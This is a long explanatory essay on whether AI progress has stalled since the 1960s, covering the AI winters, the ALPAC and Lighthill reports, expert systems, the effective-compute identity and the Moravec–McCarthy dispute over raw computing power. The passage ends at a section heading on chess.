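# Has progress in AI stalled since the 1960s, and how much does it depend on smaller transistors?

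## What would it mean for AI to have stalled?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science concerned with making machines do things people do by thinking, such as recognising a face or translating a letter. It took its name and first programme of work from a small workshop at Dartmouth College, in the United States, in 1956. Some of its founders promised a great deal. *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a historical column in Communications of the ACM, compares the field's actual results with Herbert Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would be technically able to take over any human function in an organisation in "much less than 25 years". The forecast failed, and people have argued ever since about whether AI is advancing at all, often while measuring different things.

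### Two ways to build an AI program

In the symbolic tradition, a programmer writes the rules. A medical program might hold the rule "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, consider meningitis", and the computer applies hundreds of such rules by logic. In the connectionist tradition, the program is a neural network, a web of simple units loosely modelled on brain cells, that learns from examples. The Nobel Prize's *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024), a popular account of that year's physics prize, compares ordinary software to a recipe and explains that learning by example suits problems too vague for step-by-step instructions, such as working out what a picture shows.

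The symbolic tradition had more prestige in AI's first decades. Four of the first ten winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, were AI researchers, and all four favoured the symbolic approach. Today "AI" usually means neural networks.

A neural network consists of nodes, each holding a number, and connections between nodes, each with a strength that is also a number. To find a node's value, the computer multiplies the value of each node that feeds into it by the strength of the connection, then adds up the results. Training means adjusting the strengths. The computer runs an example through the network and compares the output with the right answer. It then works out, for every connection, whether a slightly higher or lower strength would have reduced the error, and shifts the strength a little in that direction. After many examples, the network gives good answers to cases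 that were not in its training. What it has learned is stored in the strengths, which researchers count among its parameters.

### Counting operations

All of this is arithmetic, so we can count the operations. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication or an addition, on numbers with a fractional part. A network's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it.

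A tiny network might have four input nodes, four middle nodes and one output node. Every input feeds every middle node, which makes 16 connections, and every middle node feeds the output, which makes 4 more. Each of the 20 connections requires one multiplication and one addition, so running one example through the network takes about 40 operations. To learn from the example, the computer then works backwards from the output. For each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the connection strengths, and also how it depends on the values coming into that layer, so that it can carry the error back to the layer before. Each of those two calculations takes roughly as much arithmetic as the forward run, so the total is about 3 × 40 = 120 operations per example. With 1,000 examples and ten passes through the whole set, training takes about 10,000 × 120 = 1.2 million FLOP.

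The general rule comes from Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide by a research group that tracks the growth of AI:

training compute ≈ 2 × connections × 3 × examples × passes

The rule leaves out a couple of small steps at each node. These steps would add 10 operations to the tiny network's 40, an increase of 25%, but only about 0.1% to the operations in a layer connecting 1,024 nodes to 4,096.

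An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so two orders of magnitude are a factor of 100. The original Transformer, a 2017 translation network whose design underlies today's chatbots, took about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train by Epoch AI's count, nearly 13 orders of magnitude more than the tiny network in the example.

FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a machine does it. (Writers on older computers use MIPS, or million instructions per second.) If a developer keeps a network's design secret but people know something about the hardware, they can estimate the FLOP used in training by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, the top speed of each chip, and the share of that speed the chips actually reach. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts that share at 30–50% for large runs. For ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained using 2,500 chip-days, this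 method gives about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP. Such estimates can be rough. OpenAI disclosed little about GPT-4, so Epoch AI relies on secondhand reports, and it gives estimates of that kind a margin of about 31 times in either direction.

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch whose on and off states stand for 1 and 0, as the Belgian chip-research centre imec explains. One switch can do very little alone, so chips combine many. A simple adding circuit takes just under 30, according to Intel's *The Transistor's Pre-History*. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, puts 336 billion into its Rubin processor so that it can do a vast number of sums at once.

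### Four readings of "stalled"

Someone who says that AI has stalled may mean that funding has dried up and researchers have left, that nobody has had an important new idea, that AI programs have gained no new abilities, or that the computing power available to them has stopped growing. At times in the past, some of these claims have been true while others were false.

Funding and the number of people in a field do not have to rise and fall together. In the years after 1973, which some histories describe as an "AI winter" (a period in which funding and confidence fell sharply), several leading laboratories had trouble with their sponsors. Yet membership of SIGART, the main American society for people interested in AI, grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, according to figures in Communications of the ACM. This growth suggests that people were not abandoning the field, though it is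 weak evidence about the quality of research.

An idea can arrive before computers are powerful enough to make full use of it. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that recovers a stored pattern from a damaged copy. He tested it with 30 nodes and fewer than 500 parameters, then tried 100 nodes, which was too much for his computer. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, can now have more than a trillion parameters. Ideas can also advance while they are out of fashion. Many researchers lost interest in neural networks during the 1990s, but Geoffrey Hinton kept working on them, and in 2006 he and three colleagues found a way to give a many-layered network a better starting point for its training.

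Abilities are the hardest to interpret, because a score can stop rising when the task is nearly solved. Programs that read handwritten digits have been right more than 99% of the time since the early 2000s, so they have little left to gain (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*). A score can also stay the same while the cost of reaching it falls. The same paper reports that training a program to sort the photographs of ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

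Conversely, AI abilities may have improved recently without much more computing. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 newsletter essay, observes that AI systems had improved over the previous year although training compute had not grown much. Its author suspects that better training data is the reason, but acknowledges that the calculations don't fully support this explanation.

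### Effective compute

Money, ideas and computing power are all inputs to AI, and abilities are what comes out. A simple identity puts the inputs on one scale:

**effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency**

Training compute is the money spent on computing for a training run multiplied by operations per dollar, the amount of arithmetic each dollar buys. Operations per dollar depends largely on price-performance, the operations per second that one dollar of hardware provides, and also on how long and how fully the owner uses the hardware. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* reports that NVIDIA's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance.

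Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance, with the methods of some starting year set at 1. If a later method gets the same result with a tenth of the operations, its efficiency is 10. Effective compute is the number of operations the old method would have needed to match the new result.

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, wrote the identity in this form for the largest training run of the day. Hernandez and Brown (2020) had already used the idea in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They multiplied an estimated 300,000-fold growth in the computing used in the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018 by their own estimate of a 25-fold gain in efficiency, and got a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They called this the more speculative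 part of their paper, because the 25-fold estimate came from a single task, image recognition.

Since the three factors multiply, their orders of magnitude add, which makes it easy to check figures against each other. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* put growth in the cost of training leading models at 3.5 times a year and growth in chip performance per dollar at 1.49 times a year. Those are about 0.54 and 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, or 0.71 together. Epoch AI's separate figure for growth in training compute is 5 times a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. The figures cover different stretches of years, so the match is partly luck.

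A single total can hide a great deal, though. The invented numbers below show one starting point and three ways the next ten years might go.

| | Spending | Operations per dollar | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $1 million | 1 billion | 1 | 10¹⁵ |
| Everything advances | $10 million | 10 billion | 10 | 10¹⁸ |
| Chips stand still | $100 million | 1 billion | 10 | 10¹⁸ |
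| Methods stand still | $100 million | 10 billion | 1 | 10¹⁸ |

Effective compute can grow a thousandfold in a decade even if either chips or methods stop improving, as long as spending grows enough to compensate. Someone who saw only the finished AI systems could not tell which had stalled. They could tell later, when spending could no longer grow so fast. Spending that grows a hundredfold every decade goes from $1 million to $100 million, then to $10 billion, then to $1 trillion, and at some point the money runs out. If chips are still not improving then, effective compute grows only tenfold a decade, from better methods, instead of a thousandfold.

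The identity is true by definition, but it isn't a complete theory of AI. Davidson lists some of what it leaves out. It has no separate term for data, so the effect of better training examples is either omitted or counted as "algorithmic efficiency". It also treats every new idea as a reduction in the computing needed, as if the old methods could have done the job given enough operations. That is reasonable for a tweak to an existing network but less so for a fundamentally new method. Hernandez and Brown give the example of AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. They guess that enlarging a game-learning program from 2013 until it played as well might easily have taken 1,000 times more computing than AlphaGo used, though nobody ran that experiment. If the old method is blindly trying every possibility, the reduction becomes too large to mean much. Measured efficiency gains therefore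 tend to miss the ideas that made something possible for the first time.

The factors may not be independent either. The table is based on the assumption that a better method saves the same share of operations in a small training run as in a huge one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examines this assumption. If a method's advantage grows with the size of the run (a scale-dependent improvement), some of the apparently steady progress from new ideas comes from using older methods in larger runs.

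Effective compute also differs from ability. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, a direct measurement such as how well a model predicts the next word, from capabilities, the problems it can solve in the world. Performance tends to improve smoothly with more computing, but capabilities can appear abruptly, so a user might see no change for years and then a leap, even though measured performance improved the whole time.

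### The two claims

The first claim is that the important ideas in AI date from the 1960s or before, and that today's systems do better only because they run on faster machines. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, and the physicist David Deutsch have both denied, in different terms, that AI made real progress after its early years. In terms of the identity, the claim is that algorithmic efficiency has stayed close to 1 for some sixty years and that the other two factors account for all the improvement.

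The second claim is that computers will soon stop getting faster and that AI will stall as a result. For decades manufacturers made computers faster by shrinking transistors, in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number on a chip doubles about every two years, but transistors cannot shrink forever. In the identity, this is a forecast about operations per dollar. It implies a stall in AI only if neither spending nor algorithmic efficiency can make up the difference.

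In both claims, "speed" could mean the speed of each chip or of all the chips together. A company that buys a thousand chips instead of one has a thousand times the FLOP/s, even if no chip has become faster. The second claim also relies on the first, because if better methods never contributed anything, then spending more money is the only way to make progress once chips stop improving.

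## Did AI research stop during the AI winters?

The AI winters seem to be good evidence that AI stopped progressing after its early years, since a loss of funding and researchers may mean that the field had run out of ideas. The usual history has two winters. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, dates the first from the mid-1970s to 1980 and the second from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. Thomas Haigh, a historian who writes a column in Communications of the ACM, thinks that the 1970s winter never happened, and that the later one was real and lasted about twenty years.

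### A field with few sponsors

Early AI researchers needed large, expensive computers and had nothing to sell, so they had to persuade a handful of government agencies that a spectacular success was close, and they made bold promises. Besides his forecast about replacing people in organisations, Herbert Simon predicted in 1960 that machines would duplicate the brain's problem-solving abilities "within the next decade". He expected professionals to lose their jobs to computers and more of the workforce to become "mahouts [elephant drivers] and wheelbarrow pushers".

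Most of the US government's support for AI came from the Defense Department, especially its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), according to the National Academies. During the 1960s, ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than all the world's other funders combined, according to Communications of the ACM. Most of the money went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford, without competitive review or any commitment to produce specific results. Researchers had a great deal of freedom, but a policy change at one agency could seriously harm them.

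### Machine translation loses its funding

Machine translation suffered first. The Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had funded about a decade of work on it, mostly to read Russian documents, and in 1964 a committee known as ALPAC began to examine the results for them. The committee defined machine translation as turning foreign text into useful English without a human translator or editor. In its report, *Language and Machines* (National Academy of Sciences, 1966), it concluded that nobody had yet done this with general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it.

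Its evidence included a test of how well people could read Russian documents translated into English. In physics, readers of raw machine output were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. When a human editor had corrected the output first, readers were still 11% slower and their comprehension was 13% lower. The committee printed samples that help explain why. Russian has one word for "onion" and "bow", and one for "world" and "peace", so some programs printed both meanings with a slash between them. Another program translated the Russian name for guinea pigs literally, as "maritime piglets".

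The committee also asked whether machine translation was needed. About 500 translators had registered for work with the US Employment Service, which had no requests for a full-time translator. Unedited machine output cost less to produce than human translation but took about twice as long to read, so the committee calculated that human translation was cheaper for any document with more than about 20 readers.

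Hutchins (1996) argues in *ALPAC* that the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about twenty years, but that people exaggerate its effect. Projects at Harvard and two other universities had ended before the report appeared, and one at the University of Texas continued until 1975. Hutchins agrees that the translations were poor. He objects that the committee considered only the US government's need to read Russian, and that it compared the translations with the smoother output of a 1954 demonstration built to handle only a small set of sentences.

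ALPAC was judging whether one application, machine translation, was worth its cost. Its members did not think research on language had reached a dead end. Others feared that the report would also end work in computational linguistics, the use of computers to study language, so ALPAC's chairman, John Pierce, recommended spending $2.5–3 million a year on that field.

### The Lighthill report

In Britain the trouble centred on Edinburgh, where Donald Michie ran the country's most important AI laboratory. The Science Research Council, which funded university science, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to survey AI, a field in which he had never worked. The council published his survey in 1973 alongside comments from four other scientists. The official reason for the survey, given in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), was that the council was receiving more and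 more applications for AI grants and wanted an independent view.

Historians suspect other motives. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) describes quarrels at Edinburgh over administrative work and access to computers, and the council's worries about the cost of the American machines that researchers wanted. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the council gave Lighthill some direction before he began. Haigh goes further and writes that the council wanted a justification for withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill wrote approvingly that after the report AI at Edinburgh had done well while "Michie moved to the sidelines". His approval doesn't prove that the council planned this outcome.

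Lighthill divided AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, meaning practical jobs such as reading printed characters. Category C was the use of computers to test theories of the brain and nervous system. Category B was the "bridge" between them, which he also called "building robots". It covered machines and programs that imitated human skills, such as stacking blocks or playing chess, without doing a useful job. He found some respectable achievements in automation and brain research but very little in the bridge category. Without a successful bridge, he saw little reason to treat AI as a single field, since automation belonged with engineering and the brain models with biology.

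Lighthill blamed many of the disappointments on the combinatorial explosion, the extremely rapid growth in the number of possible combinations as a problem gets bigger. Suppose a program is looking for a series of moves that solves a puzzle, and it has ten possible moves at every step. There are 100 series of two moves, but 10 billion series of ten. A computer that is a thousand times faster can look only three moves further ahead in the same time. He noted that in automatic theorem proving, the explosion quickly cancelled out any advantage from more powerful computers.

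If he was right, faster machines alone could not have made existing methods work. He found that programs succeeded when their programmers supplied a large amount of human knowledge about the problem. His best example was DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. He regarded this reliance on human knowledge as a setback for the more ambitious hopes for AI, because much of the intelligence came from people.

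The argument works well against programs that search blindly, but Lighthill was worse at judging what was possible. He thought machine recognition of handwriting was "completely out of reach", and that the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been wasted. By the end of the 1990s, companies were selling products for both tasks, using methods that learned from examples.

British funding for basic AI research dried up quickly after the report. Research continued on a smaller scale, but nobody tried to launch another major programme until 1982.

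### ARPA changes its rules

Haigh doubts that a report about British research can explain a collapse of funding in other countries. American policy was changing for other reasons. During the Vietnam War, many in Congress worried that the military had too much power over university research. Haigh points to a 1973 law that barred ARPA from funding work that had no direct connection to military needs. ARPA added "Defense" to its name, becoming DARPA, and attached more conditions to its grants.

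The pressure had started more than three years before the Lighthill report came out. The Mansfield Amendment, quoted in *Department of Defense R&D in the University*, required military research to have "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Congress passed it in November 1969 and later softened some of its restrictions, according to The Portal Wiki. The amendment applied to every science the Defense Department funded, so AI laboratories would have faced stricter conditions even if their programs had been doing well.

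### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

Haigh found that the number of people interested in AI kept growing during the supposed winter, when it should have fallen or levelled off if the whole field had been affected. Membership of SIGART, the AI society of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, then almost tripled between 1973 and mid-1978. Its growth sped up slightly, from about 19% a year to more than 20%, in what were supposedly the worst years of the winter. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, so SIGART was not simply growing along with it.

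But part of the rise may be due to computing becoming much more popular with students. Haigh reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, another column in Communications of the ACM, that American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in one year at the start of the 1970s and 15,121 in 1980–81. Many new SIGART members may have been newcomers to computing who found AI interesting, and the membership figures don't distinguish them from full-time researchers.

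Haigh's other evidence is weaker. Haigh compares the nearly 1,000 registrants at the main international AI conference in 1977 with the about ten people at the Dartmouth workshop in 1956. Two figures 21 years apart show that AI grew, but not whether attendance rose or fell after 1973. Haigh also used Google's database of printed books to count how often authors wrote "artificial intelligence". The phrase became steadily more common through the 1970s, after a pause in the mid-1960s, usually described as a golden age. But the count includes uses of the phrase in books attacking AI as well as in books announcing discoveries.

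Together these counts make it hard to believe that people were abandoning AI in the 1970s. Haigh presents them only as a first step, and they don't measure funding or the quality of research. To find out whether total funding for AI fell, someone would need to add up grants from many agencies in many countries.

Many histories include a 1970s winter because some laboratories did lose money, and the people who worked in them shaped how the field remembered its past. Only a few institutions had ever received large, informally agreed ARPA contracts, so only a few could lose them. A researcher at a less famous university who had never had an ARPA contract might not have noticed a winter. Researchers and former students from the ARPA-funded institutions gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. At the 1977 conference, Simon, Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy and former students from Simon's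 circle gave six of the nine invited papers.

### Expert systems

The research of the 1970s also led to AI's first big commercial boom. Like Lighthill, many AI researchers had concluded that programs needed detailed knowledge more than clever general reasoning. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who had helped create DENDRAL, developed this idea into expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by applying rules taken from human experts.

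An expert system has two main parts. One is a collection of if-then rules, as in other symbolic programs. The other is an inference engine, a general program that decides which rules apply and combines them. Suppose a system for checking computer orders has two rules: "if the order includes a disk drive, add a disk controller" and "if the parts do not fit in the cabinet, add a second cabinet". When a customer orders a disk drive, the first rule applies, so the engine adds a controller. If the controller doesn't fit, the second rule applies and the engine adds a cabinet. It continues until no more rules apply. Specialists call this forward chaining. In backward chaining, the engine starts with a possible conclusion, such as a particular disease, and looks for facts that would support it.

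Because the two parts are separate, one engine can serve many purposes. Feigenbaum's group built a program called Mycin to diagnose blood infections, then took out the medical rules and kept the engine, which they named Emycin, for use in other fields. To add rules for a new field, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed experts, wrote down the rules and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules behind it and asked the expert what to change.

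The best-known commercial example was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC sold computers in many combinations of parts, and XCON turned each customer's order into a workable parts list for the factory. The first version had 480 rules. DEC reported that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

Results like these attracted a lot of money. Estimates of investment in expert systems for 1985 are typically around $1 billion, according to Senator. Governments also invested, partly out of fear of Japan, which had announced an ambitious national computing project. DARPA started its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, hoping to use AI in military systems such as self-driving vehicles. Britain also began to fund AI on a large scale again.

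During the boom, most AI researchers wrote their programs in the language Lisp, and several companies sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run it efficiently. But the makers of general-purpose workstations had far more customers, and they soon offered machines that could do the same work at a much lower price, so buyers no longer had a good reason to pay extra for a Lisp machine.

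### Why the market collapsed

In 1984, while AI was still attracting heavy investment, Drew McDermott of Yale told a conference panel that inflated expectations could end in disaster. He described a future in which the military projects failed, the new companies closed and scientists hurriedly renamed their research to avoid any mention of AI. He said some people were already calling this possibility the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

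Much of this prediction came true. At the end of 1987 DARPA gave up on its self-driving land vehicle, the showpiece of its Strategic Computing program, and it later moved its computing money towards high-speed numerical work. The market for expert-system software also collapsed. Companies had bought the software to rely less on scarce experts, but then had to hire a new kind of expert to maintain it. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to look after its expert systems, and few other firms could afford a similar team.

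Senator describes further weaknesses of expert systems. They gave unreliable answers in cases at the edge of their rules or outside them, and they could not learn as the world changed. Collecting the rules was the largest expense, so an inference engine without rules was worth little to a customer. Even a good system might help with only a small part of a professional's work. Doctors, for example, gained little from automatic diagnosis because they spend most of their time on other things.

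Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as ideas of uncertain practical value, moved from laboratories into start-ups, and earned Turing Awards for their inventors. Database companies such as Oracle grew enormously, while most expert-system companies struggled. The comparison suggests that the expert-system business collapsed partly because too few customers could make the product work at a reasonable cost, and not because of hype alone.

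The rules themselves did not disappear. Programmers built rule-based processing into databases and business software, usually without calling it AI.

### What grew during the long winter

Haigh dates the real winter from the late 1980s to the early 2010s. In *Between the Booms*, also in Communications of the ACM, he reports that attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell sharply, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. Grants became harder to win, so there were fewer openings for young researchers. After two AI researchers won the Turing Award in 1994, nobody else from the field won it until 2011. But Haigh found no sign that universities had dropped their AI courses or that established AI professors had left in large numbers.

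Researchers also took up new approaches during the slump. The expert systems of the 1980s relied mostly on definite statements. Judea Pearl, who won the 2011 award, developed Bayesian networks, which represent knowledge as a web of probabilities and update them as new evidence arrives. He published his main book on them in 1988, just as the boom was ending. Within a few years, many leading AI researchers had adopted probability.

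Speech recognition changed even more. Earlier researchers had tried to write down the rules of language. A group at IBM, led by Fred Jelinek, instead had a computer calculate from a large body of text how often one word follows another. If a recording could be either "I want some ice cream" or "I want some I scream", such a program picks "ice cream" without using the meaning of the words, because "ice cream" follows "some" far more often. For training text, IBM used about 100 million words of legal documents it had digitized while defending itself in antitrust cases.

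By 1984 IBM's system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. In the late 1980s the company applied similar statistical methods to translation, which ALPAC had found to be far from solved, and got excellent results. Such methods were standard in language research by about 1992, and by the end of the decade people could buy usable dictation software for a home computer.

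Neural networks also advanced in the same years. Most AI researchers had lost interest in them, partly because of Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons*, which set out the limits of the simplest networks. In 1986 three researchers popularised a method for training networks with several layers, and by 1996 a manufacturer was building Bell Labs' digit-reading networks into cheque-processing machines.

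Much of this work took place outside AI departments, and the people doing it often preferred names such as "machine learning" or "pattern recognition". IBM did not consider its speech research AI. Some of Haigh's evidence for the long winter is therefore as hard to interpret as his evidence against the earlier one. He finds that by 2010 authors were writing "artificial intelligence" less than a third as often as at the peak in the 1980s. This shows that the name had fallen out of fashion, but the count excludes research that went by other names. The slump may also have been less severe outside Britain and the United States. In South Korea, for instance, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

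### What stalled in each decade

In the 1960s, funding stalled for one application of AI, machine translation, because translation systems had stopped improving. ARPA was still funding AI research generously at MIT and Stanford.

In the 1970s funding stalled in Britain and at some of the leading American laboratories, but interest in AI kept growing. The idea that programs needed specialised knowledge also spread, and it made expert systems possible.

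AI kept advancing in the early 1980s, when it had more funding than ever and its first profitable uses. From about 1987, funding fell and expert systems ran into problems, but other researchers made rapid progress with statistics and neural networks.

If funding for work labelled AI ever stalled, it was most likely in the 1990s and 2000s. Ideas and abilities probably kept advancing, since computers learned to take dictation and read cheques in those years.

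## Were early programs held back by slow computers or missing ideas?

Some of the methods that succeeded in the 1990s were already years old, so AI may have been held back before then more by slow computers than by missing ideas. Hans Moravec argued in 1976, as a graduate student at Stanford University, that the main obstacle was a lack of computing power. His adviser, John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, thought the field lacked ideas.

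### An argument at Stanford

Moravec was trying to make a vehicle steer around obstacles with a television camera. His program ran on a PDP-10, the standard computer for AI research at the time, and took several minutes to process each camera frame. As Moravec (1976) explained in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he had to process tens of frames to find out whether a change had helped, so each experiment took hours. He could not try some promising ideas because they would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100.

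In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), Moravec estimated how much slower the PDP-10 was than human vision. He reckoned that the visual system handles ten images a second, each of about a million points, and applies about 1,000 simple operations to each image, such as picking out edges. That makes 10,000 whole-image operations a second. The PDP-10 took 160 seconds to do one, so it was 10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec allowed a factor of about ten for clever programs that could skip parts of the picture, which still left the PDP-10 at least 100,000 times too slow.

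Moravec compared AI to early aviation. Even a clumsy aeroplane will fly if its engine is powerful enough, and its builders can then improve it, but builders with a weak engine need a nearly perfect design to get off the ground. Moravec thought AI researchers were like the builders with a weak engine. He wrote that "brute force" solutions, which rely on large amounts of computing, were already known for most AI problems, and that researchers were wasting years looking for substitutes that needed less computing and might not exist.

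McCarthy (1976) replied within weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"*. He wrote that existing computers, if programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision, but that with the ideas of the day, even a billion times more processing power might not be enough.

McCarthy called the claim about brute force "simply false", and he had a good argument. A slow computer gives the same answer as a fast one, only later. By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 could apply all 1,000 operations to one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and the newer KL-10 could do it in 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours. If Moravec knew a brute-force solution to vision, he could leave it running overnight and show everyone the result. McCarthy pointed out that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

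This is a strong reply to the claim that the solutions were already known, but it doesn't address Moravec's complaint about experiments. Suppose a researcher has to try 100 versions of a program on ten pictures each before finding one that works. At nine hours a picture, that takes 9,000 hours, just over a year of non-stop computing. Slow machines can therefore cause a shortage of ideas. McCarthy partly accepted this, adding that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the millionfold increase Moravec wanted.

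Neither Moravec nor McCarthy changed his mind much. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls McCarthy joking that AI needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". McCarthy (2007), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, still held that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough, "if only we knew how to program them". They may have kept disagreeing partly because they worked on different problems. McCarthy wanted programs to reason by logic from a store of facts, which may take little arithmetic. Moravec (2000), in *Ripples and Puddles*, granted that McCarthy's view could seem plausible for reasoning but called it "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second.

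### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec later noticed that the computers in AI laboratories had hardly become faster for three decades, although computers in general had improved enormously. He calls this "the long stall" in *Power and Presence* (1998). The table uses his prices, and its last column divides speed by price.

| Period | Price of a typical AI research computer | Speed | Speed per $1 million |
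|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | $10 million | about 1 MIPS | 0.1 MIPS |
| 1970s | $1 million | about 1 MIPS | 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | $100,000 | about 1 MIPS | 10 MIPS |
| Late 1980s | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS | 100 MIPS |

From each row to the next, a dollar buys ten times as much speed, but the researcher's machine costs a tenth as much, so its speed stays the same. Grants had shrunk, and more people were sharing the money. By the late 1980s, the $10 million that once bought a single computer could buy 1,000 workstations. AI as a whole had far more computing power, but it was spread over so many machines that no single program could use much of it.

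Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimates that general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990. This matches his doubling times of two years from 1960 to 1980, which give about 1,000-fold growth, and 18 months during the 1980s, which give about 100-fold growth.

Although computer speeds stayed at 1 MIPS, each researcher got a larger share of that power. Many people used a PDP-10 at once, and Moravec estimated in the 1970s that each got about a tenth of its power, whereas the owner of a 1-MIPS workstation had all of it. A researcher in 1988 may therefore have had about ten times as much computing power as one in 1975, but that closed only a tiny part of the gap Moravec had calculated.

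Moravec used the long stall to argue that AI badly needed faster machines. It is also evidence against the claim that AI has only ever advanced through faster machines. If the power available to each program barely changed before 1990, hardware speed cannot explain much of AI's progress in those years, such as expert systems that were useful to businesses.

The computers used for AI finally began to get faster after 1990, because researchers had stopped moving to cheaper ones. Personal computers reached 10 MIPS by 1993 and more than 100 by 1997. Moravec lists abilities that arrived with the extra power. Good programs for reading printed text appeared when ordinary computers reached about 10 MIPS, and programs that could learn unusual typefaces from examples appeared at about 100. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that had defeated mathematicians for sixty years.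 It took five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and would have taken nearly five years at 1 MIPS. McCarthy could fairly say that the old machines were capable of finding the proof, but Moravec could reply that nobody would have run a program for that long.

The timing fits Moravec's theory but doesn't prove it, since methods were improving too. IBM's speech recognition, for example, needed a new method before faster computers could bring it into homes.

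### How much computing does a brain do?

In his 1998 paper, Moravec also estimated how much computing power would be enough. He started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand fairly well what it does and engineers have written programs that do similar work.

About a million nerve fibres run from the retina to the brain. Each signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions to make one such detection, and the retina processes about ten images a second:

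1 million detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 1 billion instructions per second = 1,000 MIPS

Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS

Moravec's figure for the retina is more reliable than his figure for the whole brain, because it compares a piece of tissue with a program that does the same job. To extend it to the whole brain, he had to assume that all brain tissue does as much computing for its size as the retina does. The ratio of sizes is also rough. He describes the retina as less than a square centimetre in area and half a millimetre thick, which would make a brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres at least 30,000 times larger. A ratio of 100,000 would require a retina of only about a third of a square centimetre.

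In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg preferred to compare the brain and the retina by number of neurons. The retina has about 100 million and the brain has between 100 billion and a trillion, or 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. This lowers the estimate to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS. Sandberg also estimated 10 billion MIPS from the number of signals passing between groups of cells in the brain's outer layer.

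Moravec defended scaling by volume rather than by neuron count. Two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one neuron of twice the size, so he expected brains to have evolved to do as much computing as possible per unit of volume, however many cells that took. He admitted that the retina is unusual tissue and that his estimate could be too high or too low. His estimate of the brain's computing power had risen a hundredfold over the years, from a million MIPS in the 1970s, based on how often neurons switch on and off, to 10 million, based on the retina and a count of neurons, and then to 100 million when he switched to volume.

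All these estimates lie between 1 million and 10 billion MIPS, a range wide enough to make a date hard to forecast. Computers would take about 13 years to get from the lowest estimate to the highest if their speed doubled every year, and about 27 years if it doubled every two years. But the range makes little difference to the 1976 argument, because even the lowest estimate is a million times the speed of a PDP-10.

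McCarthy could accept any of these numbers and still believe that a better program would need far less power than a brain. The estimate also assumes a great deal of programming skill. Dividing 100 million MIPS among 100 billion neurons leaves 1,000 instructions a second for each. Moravec says this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can send 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. His figure is for efficient programs that reproduce the combined work of about a thousand neurons at a time, and nobody knew how to write such programs for most of the brain.

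### Chess, which had the fast machines

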